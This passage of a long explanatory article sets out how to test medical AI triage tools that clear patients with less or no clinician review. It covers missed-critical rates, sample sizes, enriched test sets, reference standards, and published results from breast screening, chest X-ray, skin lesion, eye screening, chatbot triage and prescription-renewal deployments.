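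None of the three rules could therefore pass at 1%, and Li and Yu report their results as descriptive, without a guarantee. At 5%, the chest X-ray and skin rules passed. On the chest X-rays, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 4.68% to 0.54% of severe cases. It also tripled the average cost that clinicians had assigned to the chosen actions, from 0.39 to 1.18, on a scale where always taking the safe action scores 2.94. When the researchers added specialist referral as an option and gave it a low enough cost, the rule referred every patient. A hospital should therefore consider its specialists' capacity when setting the cost of a referral.

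A rule that passes overall may not be safe for every disease. The skin images included 302 melanomas but only 42 squamous cell carcinomas. The rule made no harmful errors on those 42, but the true rate could still have been as high as 21.6%, so Li and Yu did not certify the rule for that cancer even at a 5% limit. Without the strict correction, a single test at 5% would still need 59 cases with no harmful errors.

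Nobody knows which patients have a squamous cell carcinoma until after the diagnosis, so a hospital can't avoid this problem by sending every such case to a dermatologist. It could defer every lesion for which the model can't rule out that cancer, but this would miss any carcinoma that the model confidently classifies as harmless. Measuring how often that happens requires more confirmed cases.

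## Testing whether the rule catches the critical cases

The invented hospital lowered its cut-off until the tool released only one of 200 critical films. Suppose the new cut-off is 0.1%. The hospital picked that number to suit those 200 films, so they can't show how the rule will do on other patients. For that it needs a separate test:

1. Write down which findings count as critical before anyone sees the tool's outputs.
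2. Fix the cut-off, the software version and every processing step that affects the score.
3. Have people who can't see the tool's output establish the correct answer for each film.
4. Run the tool on films that played no part in training it or choosing the cut-off.
5. Divide the unsafe releases by the number of critical films, and calculate a confidence interval (the range of true rates that are compatible with the result).
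6. Repeat the calculation for each site, X-ray machine and important group of patients.
7. Have a clinician read every unsafe release.

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends many of the same precautions to makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The guidance excludes software that sorts cases, but the same biases can affect both kinds.

### Deciding everything beforehand

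Suppose the test finds four unsafe releases among 400 critical films, and the team then decides that two of those lungs had collapsed too slightly to count as critical. The missed-critical rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, although the tool hasn't changed. The team can prevent this by defining a critical case before the test, for example by setting a minimum size for the collapse.

Reusing the same test films also makes a rule look safer than it is. A rule that misses 1.5% of critical films has about a 5% chance of missing none in a test of 200 critical films. If a developer tried 20 such rules and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one missed none. The FDA therefore discourages companies from testing a retrained model on old test cases. A company that does so anyway should draw the cases at random from a growing collection, limit how often it uses each one,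 log every access and keep individual results away from the developers.

### How many critical films are enough

If the tool misses none of 200 critical films, its true missed-critical rate could still be about 1.5%, the rate at which a test this size has a 5% chance of finding no misses. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of patients, which here gives 3/200, or 1.5%. A statistics page from the University of York replaces the 5% chance with 2.5%, as is conventional for two-sided intervals, which raises the limit for 200 films to 1.8%. The hospital should say which version it used.

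Showing that the miss rate is below 0.5% takes 598 critical films with no misses. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital would need about 30,000 consecutive films to find that many. A test that allows for any misses has to be larger still.

| Unsafe releases in the test | Critical films needed to show a rate below 1% | Critical films needed to show a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 598 |
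| 1 | 473 | 947 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,258 |

The smallest test is often a poor choice because good rules tend to fail it, so a failure is weak evidence that a rule is unsafe. A rule that misses 0.5% of critical films, half the hospital's limit of 1%, has only a 22% chance of missing none in 299. With 913 critical films, the hospital could accept up to four misses, and the same rule would pass about half the time.

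The hospital also has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it kept adding films after each miss until the result looked acceptable, a rule that breaks the limit would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

### One missed tumour in 342

Ocak and Çatak (2026), in *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, trained a model to classify bone X-rays as normal, benign tumour or malignant tumour. It classified one of 342 malignant images as normal, a rate of 0.29% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 1.62%). The observed rate meets their target of at most 1%, but the interval doesn't rule out a true rate above it.

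A confidence interval accounts for chance in the selection of test images, but not for a test that was too easy, as this one probably was. Each tumour image was cropped to a box that radiologists had drawn around the tumour, while the normal images were cropped to the middle 70%. In practice, nobody draws a box around a tumour before the software analyses the image. When Ocak and Çatak used whole images, two versions of the model classified 19 and 21 of the 342 malignant images as normal, or about 6%, which is far outside the interval for the cropped images.

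The model also called 37 malignant images benign. Ocak and Çatak argue that a benign result would still lead to further tests. But if a hospital released images with a benign result, the unsafe releases would be 38 of 342, or 11%.

Comparing two versions of a tool takes far more cases than testing one. Adding details such as the patient's age reduced the number of malignant images called normal from two to one, which could easily be luck. Ocak and Çatak estimate that confirming that the rate had halved would take 3,000 to 5,000 malignant images per version. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 8,000.

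Their safety rule shows why the hospital should fix the processing steps as well as the cut-off. They suggest sending any image with a confidence below 80% to a clinician, because none of the misclassified malignant images they inspected had a confidence above 76%. They chose the 80% cut-off after seeing those errors, and only from the best-performing parts of the data, as they acknowledge. The correctly classified malignant examples in the paper had confidences of 64% to 71%, so the rule would have sent those to a clinician too.

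Ocak and Çatak also tried rescaling the model's confidences to match its accuracy. If the model gave a wrong answer 76% confidence and a single alternative the other 24%, their scaling factor would raise the 76% to about 98%, and the 80% rule would let the wrong answer through. A developer could make that change as a routine improvement without realising that it had disabled the safeguard.

### Adding critical cases to the test

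A hospital that can't wait for 30,000 films can enrich the test set by adding critical films from its archive or from other hospitals. This solves the shortage of critical cases but distorts every figure that depends on prevalence.

Suppose the invented hospital tests 600 critical films and 2,000 others, and the tool releases three of the critical films and 1,220 of the others. The missed-critical rate is 3 of 600, or 0.5%, and enrichment doesn't distort it if the added films are typical. But the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, so the rule hasn't yet met the hospital's limit. The other figures need to be recalculated for a prevalence of 2%.

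| Measure | In the enriched test | Among 10,000 ordinary films |
|---|---|---|
| Critical films | 600 of 2,600 (23%) | 200 (2%) |
| Films sent to a radiologist | 1,377 (53%) | About 4,020 (40%) |
| Critical films among those released | 3 of 1,223 (about 1 in 400) | 1 of about 5,980 |

The same correction applies to predicted risks. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Triage Score for Medication-Related Osteonecrosis* describes a score that estimates the risk of a drug-related disease, in which the jawbone dies, for patients with osteoporosis who are having a tooth removed. In the study, 52.1% of patients had the disease, far more than in ordinary practice, and the rate in the highest-risk group was 83.5%. If one patient in 100 developed the disease, the risk in that group would be about 4.5%. A dentist who relied on the 83.5% figure might refuse an extraction that the patient needed.

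Recalculation cannot fix a test whose critical cases are unusually easy. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' collections may contain more obvious disease and better images than screening programmes do. Suppose a tool misses 0.1% of obvious collapsed lungs and 3% of subtle ones. It would miss 1.55% overall in a hospital where the two kinds are equally common, but 0.39% in a collection where 90% are obvious.

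The FDA accepts test sets enriched with diseased cases or with cases that clinicians find difficult, but notes that both can introduce bias. It advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them. If the invented hospital looked for extra critical films only among those the tool had flagged, the tool would have caught every added film by definition. Searching for patients who later received a chest drain would avoid this, though it would miss critical patients who never got one.

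### Testing each site and group

A cut-off that works on one manufacturer's images can fail on another's. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested this with three AI systems and Swedish breast screening images. When they set the cut-off on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers than with a cut-off set on GE images. When they applied a GE cut-off to Philips images, detection rose by 11% to 33%, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. The women at the different sites were similar in age, breast density and cancer rate, so differences between patients probably don't explain these results.

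Dividing a test into groups leaves fewer critical cases in each. If the hospital's 598 critical films come equally from three machines and the tool misses none, the overall miss rate is below 0.5%, but the rate on any one machine could still be 1.5%.

The FDA asks for enough cases from important groups to calculate a confidence interval for each. It doesn't expect every group to be large enough for statistical proof unless the company makes a specific claim about that group. For a group as small as the 20 patients with curved spines, the hospital could keep sending the films to a radiologist until it has tested more of these cases.

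### Why the usual scores can't answer the question

Two models can have almost identical results on the standard measures but release very different numbers of critical patients. Suppose model A scores 190 of the 200 critical films above every non-critical film and the other ten below every non-critical film. Model B scores all 200 critical films above 95% of the non-critical films and below the other 5%. With each model, the hospital sends the 690 highest-scoring films to a radiologist and releases the rest.

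| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coverage | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Unsafe releases | 10 | 0 |
| Missed-critical rate | 5% | 0% |

AUROC averages over all pairs of critical and non-critical films, so a few critical films with very low scores barely affect it. Coverage measures how many films are released, regardless of whether they are critical. Accuracy counts an unsafe release as one error among 10,000 films, with the same weight as a false alarm. Changing the cut-off would not make model A safe either, because its ten missed films have the lowest scores and would be released first.

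### When referring uncertain cases made the scores worse

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that selective prediction often worsened a model's results on the cases it kept, when it should improve them. They trained models on 7,841 samples of intensive care records and chest X-rays from one American hospital to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had. Two of the models used either the records or the X-rays alone, and three combined them.

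MedFuse, the best of the five, had an average AUROC of 0.739 across all patients. The researchers then removed the patients with the most uncertain predictions, as if referring them to an expert, and recalculated the AUROC for the rest. It averaged 0.705 across different referral rates. The results varied greatly by condition.

| Condition | Share of training patients who had it | AUROC for all patients | Average AUROC with referral |
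|---|---|---|---|
| Disorders of blood fats | 41% | 0.696 | 0.766 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 11% | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Heart attack | 9% | 0.713 | 0.633 |
| Stroke and similar conditions | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to calibration that differs between patients with and without a condition. MedFuse's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points over all patients, but by 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 among those who didn't. Conditions with larger gaps among affected patients tended to have worse results with referral, and the other two combined models showed the same pattern.

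A gap like this can appear even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 8% risk of stroke, and eight of them have one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it was 92% confident that each of those eight patients would not have a stroke. It was wrong about all eight, so the gap among them is 92 points. The figures for heart attacks suggest that the model confidently missed cases, although the paper describes the problem as overconfidence in positive predictions. The gap was 87 points among patients who had had a heart attack and 8 points among those who hadn't. A model that always predicted "no heart attack" with roughly 90% confidence would produce similar gaps.

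This also explains why temperature scaling, the simplest remedy, left the average at 0.705. It makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by the same factor. That doesn't change which patients' predictions are the most uncertain, so the same patients get referred.

Two remedies that changed the training did better. Penalising errors more heavily when a patient had one of the rarer conditions raised the average to 0.764, and a method called group-aware priors raised it to 0.729. However, the gains from the heavier penalty varied widely between individual conditions and were rarely statistically significant. The penalty also reduced the error in the predicted probabilities from 50 to 21 among patients with a condition but increased it from 6 to 20 among those without it, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is worst.

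A lower AUROC among the remaining patients doesn't prove that the rule is dangerous. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have a stroke. The model gives 60 of them a risk of 30% and the other 20 a risk of 2%, the same as nearly everyone else. A rule that refers uncertain cases sends the 60 to a clinician. The model can't distinguish the remaining 20 from healthy patients, so the AUROC falls to about 0.5, even though a clinician reviews three-quarters of the patients who have strokes. The study shows that selective prediction can leave a model with patients it judges badly. An assessor would still need the missed-critical rate to know how many of those patients the rule would wrongly release.

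### Checking the rule when a disease becomes rarer

Moving a model to a hospital where the condition is less common can make its predicted risks too high. Developers often correct this by shifting all the risks until their average matches the new hospital's rate. Li and colleagues tested whether this correction is safe, using data from 123 lung cancer patients. They divided the patients at random into three groups: 31 to correct the risks, 31 to set the cut-off and 61 to test the resulting rule. They repeated the process with 200 random divisions.

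Before the correction, the rule with a single cut-off released nobody. Afterwards, it sent only 42.5% of patients to review, but the correction also led it to release 39% of the patients who went on to die, and at least 77% of them in the worst one in 20 divisions. The share of prediction sets that contained the right answer hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. (Papers on conformal prediction call this share "coverage", a term that elsewhere can mean the share of cases a tool decides alone.) The correction therefore looks like a success if it is judged only by coverage and the share of patients sent to review.

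The correction doesn't always have this effect. With a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, the rule released 41% of the patients who died whether or not the researchers corrected the risks. The correction also made no difference when patients who died and patients who survived had separate cut-offs, because it doesn't change the order of patients within either group. A hospital therefore has to test its own combination of model, correction and cut-off.

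Li and colleagues recommend reporting the share of critical patients that the rule releases, the share of released patients who are critical, and the share of all patients sent to review, including those flagged as urgent. They also plot unsafe releases against the amount of review for a range of error limits, so a hospital can see how much extra review each reduction in risk would require.

The researchers' own test was too small to show that any version of the rule was safe. A test group of 61 patients contains about 14 who died, and even a rule that released none of those 14 could have a true rate of releasing 19% of patients who will die. Repeating the division into cut-off and test groups 200 times shows how much the results depend on the division, but every repeat uses the same 28 deaths. Using more patients to set the cut-off leaves fewer for the test. When the researchers used 61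 to set it, the remaining 31 included only about seven deaths.

### When the correct answers are wrong

Every missed-critical rate depends on a reference standard, the method used to decide which patients really had the condition. It might be a biopsy, a later scan or the opinion of several specialists. If the reference standard misses a critical case and the tool releases it, the evaluation counts the release as correct.

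Suppose the invented hospital relies on the original radiology reports, which identify 200 critical films, and the tool releases 10 of them. Another 20 films are also critical, but the radiologists missed them. These are probably harder than average for the tool too, so suppose it releases 12 of them. The measured missed-critical rate is then 5%, but the true rate is 22 of 220, or 10%. Testing more films would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate without revealing the problem.

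Schurz and colleagues show how much the reference standard matters in breast screening. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within a set time after her mammogram, and scored the same set of radiologists' readings using four different time limits.

| Time allowed for a diagnosis | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
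| 48 months | 33% |

With a short limit, most of the cancers counted are ones the radiologists found, since their reading led to the diagnosis. A longer limit adds cancers they missed, but also some that had not yet appeared or were too small for anyone to see. Schurz and colleagues consider 36 months the shortest limit that doesn't favour the radiologists over the AI systems. A collapsed lung becomes apparent much sooner than a slow-growing tumour, so a suitable limit for the invented hospital might be a few days.

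Some patients never get a confirmed diagnosis or outcome. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, notes that laboratory confirmation was generally available only for patients who had surgery, so the studies left out patients whose doctors had only monitored the lump. Li and colleagues had to exclude patients whose records ended before two years without a recorded death. If a tool's output determines who gets further tests, the patients it wrongly releases are the least likely to receive a diagnosis that would reveal the error.

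To find such cases, the hospital could have radiologists reread some of the released films. A random sample is inefficient because critical films are rare among them. At the earlier cut-off of 0.3%, four of the 6,000 released films were critical, and a random sample of 600 would have a 66% chance of containing none of them. The hospital would probably find more by rereading the films of released patients who came back within a week, had a CT scan or died. It would still need a random sample to estimate how many critical films that search had missed.

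FDA recommends that the specialists who set the reference standard be different people from the clinicians whose performance with the software is being measured. It also asks companies to explain how they combined conflicting opinions. In the invented hospital, two radiologists could read each film separately, without seeing the tool's score, and a third could settle disagreements.

A clinician who reads the unsafe releases may find that some are labelling mistakes. Removing only those would bias the result in the tool's favour, because nobody has looked for labelling mistakes that made the tool look safer. The hospital should send the disputed films back to the specialists mixed with films that the tool handled correctly, without saying which are which. If the test produced no unsafe releases, the clinician can instead read the critical films that scored just above the cut-off, since a small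 change in exposure could have led the tool to release them.

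## Results from tools that clear patients with less or no clinician review

Testing a tool on stored cases doesn't affect any patient's care, but some health services have let a model help decide whether a patient gets a second reader, a specialist or any clinician at all. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have tried two rules with the same software and, in one trial, followed the women for two years.

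### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested using a second radiologist only for the riskiest mammograms. The Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. If the software produced no score, which happened for 306 of the first 39,996 women, the mammogram went through the usual reading process.

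Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported a safety check on the first 80,000 women in their trial, half of whom had double reading without AI. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings with AI.

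| Score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

These counts leave out the cancers that radiologists missed. To find those, the trial used interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. In earlier studies of the same software, about 55% of interval cancers followed mammograms that scored below 10, so the table understates the risk of cancer at low scores.

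The final results appeared in 2026, after two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among 105,915 women. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the counts, 82 with AI and 93 without, as a benefit of AI. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so the trial is weak evidence that using one reader for most women prevented missed cancers, but good evidence that it did not cause many more.

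Sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. The published percentages and interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so most of the rise came from the 76 extra cancers found rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have harmed the woman. In the safety check, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ (they had not spread into surrounding tissue), and low-grade cancers of this kind may never spread. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

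The result also depends on the radiologists. All 16 worked in one unit, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed them the scores, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and look harder at images with high ones. They warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the scores over time. A programme with less experienced readers can't assume that the same rule would be as safe.

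### No radiologist for low-risk mammograms

In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*) tested a triage rule using the same version of Transpara. Under the rule, mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 were called normal without any radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with help from the software. For safety, two radiologists also read every mammogram as usual, without AI, so the trial could compare both approaches on the same 31,301 women.

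The rule released 19,917 mammograms, or 63.6%. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the two approaches together found 252 cancers.

| | Ordinary double reading | AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only the other approach found | 54 | 24 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

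Of the 24 cancers that the AI rule missed, 11 were on released mammograms, and radiologists working with the software missed the other 13. The release step therefore had a missed-critical rate of at least 11 in 252 (4.4%), and the true rate may be higher because neither approach found every cancer. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were on tomosynthesis exams, which produce a three-dimensional image of the breast. This gives programmes that use tomosynthesis a reason to be more cautious about the rule.

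The increase in cancers found came from the mammograms that radiologists still read, where the software's marks and scores presumably helped them find more. Leaving the other mammograms unread could only reduce the number found. A programme could keep the gain and also have one radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, as in MASAI. In Córdoba this would have added 19,917 readings, reducing the saving from 63.6% to about 32%.

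The two trials give a rough estimate of how much extra reading it takes to find one cancer. In Córdoba, radiologists would read about 1,800 low-scoring mammograms for each cancer found if they caught all 11, and in Sweden they read about 5,000. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is 36 to 100 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer. Some programmes would find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere, for example to shorten the wait for women with high scores.

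Recalls also rose, by about 220 women for 30 additional cancers detected, and the increase was too large to meet the trial's standard. The Córdoba results don't apply to other products. Vara's certified software, which also reports normal exams without a radiologist, would need a separate count of cancers among the women it clears.

### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Chest X-rays are harder to clear than mammograms because a tool has to rule out many diseases at once. Most researchers have therefore designed their tools to clear only X-rays with no abnormalities. This rule is safer but limits the time saved, because radiologists still have to read X-rays with harmless findings such as old scars.

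In a Danish study of 1,529 patients from four hospitals, a commercial tool could have correctly cleared 120 chest X-rays, or 7.8%. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the share as 11.6% for outpatients and 6.2% for emergency patients. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the study had a strong reference standard, in which two chest radiologists judged the X-rays without seeing the tool's results and a third settled disagreements. A later multicentre study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, found that a tool could clear half of the normal X-rays. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so the tool could clear 15% of the total.

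Patients outside hospital are healthier, so a tool might clear far more of their chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites disease rates of 1% to 20% on chest X-rays. Critical X-rays would also be rarer, so an assessor would need many more X-rays to measure how often the tool misses a critical one.

The largest of these tests was a silent trial at five hospital sites in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool for 12 months on 63,083 chest X-rays from adults while radiologists reported all of them as usual. The tool classified 12,422 X-rays (20%) as normal. Software then extracted findings from the radiologists' reports to identify the X-rays on which the tool and the radiologist disagreed.

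The published percentages imply that the reports described something abnormal on about 750 of the 12,422 films. In 412 of these cases, the text software had misread the report. Experts examined the other 340 or so and judged that the tool had missed a clinically significant finding on 31. Most of these findings were subtle or overlapped other structures.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 films. Among the films that the tool would have released, the rate is 0.25%. A missed-critical rate would instead divide the misses by the number of films with clinically significant findings in the whole year. If 2% of the films had such findings, as in the invented hospital, the tool would have missed 31 of about 1,260, or 2.5%, which is well above that hospital's limit of 1%.

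The experts also reviewed only disagreements, so nobody rechecked the roughly 11,670 films on which the tool and the radiologist both found nothing. Radiologists miss critical findings too, as the earlier Danish comparison of a tool with radiology reports showed. The 31 are therefore only the cases that the tool missed and a radiologist caught. That is the right number for estimating how many more cases a hospital would miss without the radiologist, but it understates how many ill patients the tool would clear.

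None of these studies left a film unread. A UK hospital that wanted to leave films unread would also have to decide who is responsible for errors, because *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* finds no accountability framework for them.

Using a tool only to change the order in which radiologists read films is less risky, because they still read every film, but it may achieve less than hospitals expect. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 films that family doctors had requested. On randomly chosen days, films that the tool flagged went to the front of the queue. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without, a difference that chance could easily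 explain. Reading a film sooner does little for a patient if most of the wait comes afterwards, while the hospital books a scan.

### Skin lesions in the English health service

Family doctors in England refer patients with suspicious moles and other skin lesions to an urgent cancer pathway, and most of those lesions are harmless. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses images of the lesion. If it classifies the lesion as benign, it can discharge the patient without review by a dermatologist. Other patients go on to specialist review.

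The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and devices. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), asked for more research on DERM and a competitor before the NHS used either, but the final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows DERM. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes this as a conditional three-year recommendation while the NHS gathers evidence on how well the tool works and whether it is worth the cost. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

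NICE concluded, in a passage that Skin Analytics quotes, that DERM may identify cancers about as accurately as dermatologists do, in person or from photographs, and could halve the number of referrals to them. Similar accuracy is limited evidence that discharging patients is safe, because a tool can match radiologists' sensitivity and still make more of the critical misses, as the Danish chest X-ray comparison showed. For DERM, the important number is how many discharged patients have melanoma, which can spread and kill, rather than a slow-growing skin cancer that a doctor can still remove months later.

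A study that relies on biopsy results would miss every melanoma among the patients DERM discharges, because those patients don't have a biopsy. The NHS could instead look up every discharged patient in the cancer registry a year or two later, much as the MASAI researchers used a registry to find cancers.

NICE also recommends that a dermatologist review patients with skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale, after DERM has assessed them. Skin Analytics says that DERM's regulatory approval covers discharging patients of all skin types, but that its platform supports the extra review. Skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin, so a study would need a very large number of these patients to show that the tool is safe for them. The extra review protects them in the meantime and can provide that evidence if the NHS records DERM's result alongside the dermatologist's.

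### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight. Regular photographs of the retina reveal the damage while it is still treatable. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that reads these photographs and gives an immediate result without a specialist checking it. In 900 people with diabetes, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets the researchers had agreed with the US regulator.

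At that sensitivity, the system would wrongly clear about one in eight people with the disease. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for collapsed lungs. It is easier to defend here because the damage usually develops over years and the next screening gives another chance to find it. Patients who would otherwise not have been screened are also better off. But this defence doesn't hold for patients who take a clear result as a reason not to come back, so a clinic should track whether the people it clears attend their next appointment.

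An eye-screening tool also needs a rule for photographs that are too dark or blurred to grade. The safe rule is to take another photograph and, if that fails too, refer the patient to an eye specialist. If ten of 100 patients with the disease have ungradable photographs, a tool with a sensitivity of 87.2% catches about 78 of the other 90. About 88 of the 100 then reach a specialist if the clinic refers everyone with ungradable photographs, but only about 78 do if staff treat a missing result as normal. A clinic assessing such a tool should therefore check whether the published sensitivity includes patients without a usable photograph.

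### A chatbot that rates urgency

A consumer chatbot can influence who gets care before any clinician knows they are ill. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how it rates urgency in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

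epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers gave the chatbot written cases and asked it to choose among four levels of urgency. They collected 960 answers across 21 areas of medicine. In 52% of its answers to emergency cases, the chatbot rated the case as less urgent than it was. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood) or whose breathing was failing to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was also right about only 35% of non-urgent cases, which would send many people to a doctor unnecessarily.

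OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. Other critics objected that the chatbot had to answer by picking one of four letters. In a retest, three models were right in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time they could answer in their own words. The answer format can therefore change the result greatly, and 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often the chatbot misleads real users.

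The format objection is weaker for a product that works by category. If a hospital's software books appointments according to the letter the model picks, that letter determines when the patient is seen, regardless of what the model would have written in a paragraph. An assessor should test the output that the hospital will use.

The study also found that the chatbot was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when the description included a remark playing down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If 20% of answers were not urgent enough without such a remark, an odds ratio of that size would raise the share to about 75%. The format is also unlikely to explain this finding, because both sides of the comparison used the same four letters. People often play down their own symptoms or repeat a relative's reassurance, so an assessor should include such remarks in any test of a tool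 that rates urgency.

Critics also argue that someone in a real emergency is more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. That is probably true of a stroke, which the chatbot handled well. The argument is less convincing for ketoacidosis, which can begin with thirst, nausea and tiredness, because someone who doesn't recognise these as signs of an emergency might ask a chatbot whether to wait.

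The study and the retest both used written cases, so neither shows how many people stayed at home because of the advice and came to harm. Measuring this would require following real users, including those who never saw a doctor.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system, made by Doctronic, can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy rules, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

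Utah's pilot of AI prescription refills covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes high-risk drugs. The system checks the patient's identity, looks for reasons why the drug might be unsafe, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. A physician reviews its output for the first 250 patients. Even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%.

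Results from the first five months came out in May. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed a new blood test. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages give the following numbers:

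| | Physician saw no need for further checks | Physician wanted further checks |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System passed the case to a physician | 87 | 193 |

Physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more attention, and the system would have renewed 65 of those, or a quarter. That is much less reassuring than 91% agreement. This doesn't mean the system would approve a quarter of dangerous renewals, because a patient can usually take a familiar drug for another month without a recent blood test. An assessor would have to grade the possible harm in each of the 65 cases, considering factors such as the drug involved and what the missing information might have shown.

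The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine that interacts badly with the old one, the system and the physician might both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require the system to have access to the patient's existing health record. It assessed the benefits relative to the information US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. A fair comparison needs that baseline, because a busy clinic may renew a drug after only a brief look at the chart.

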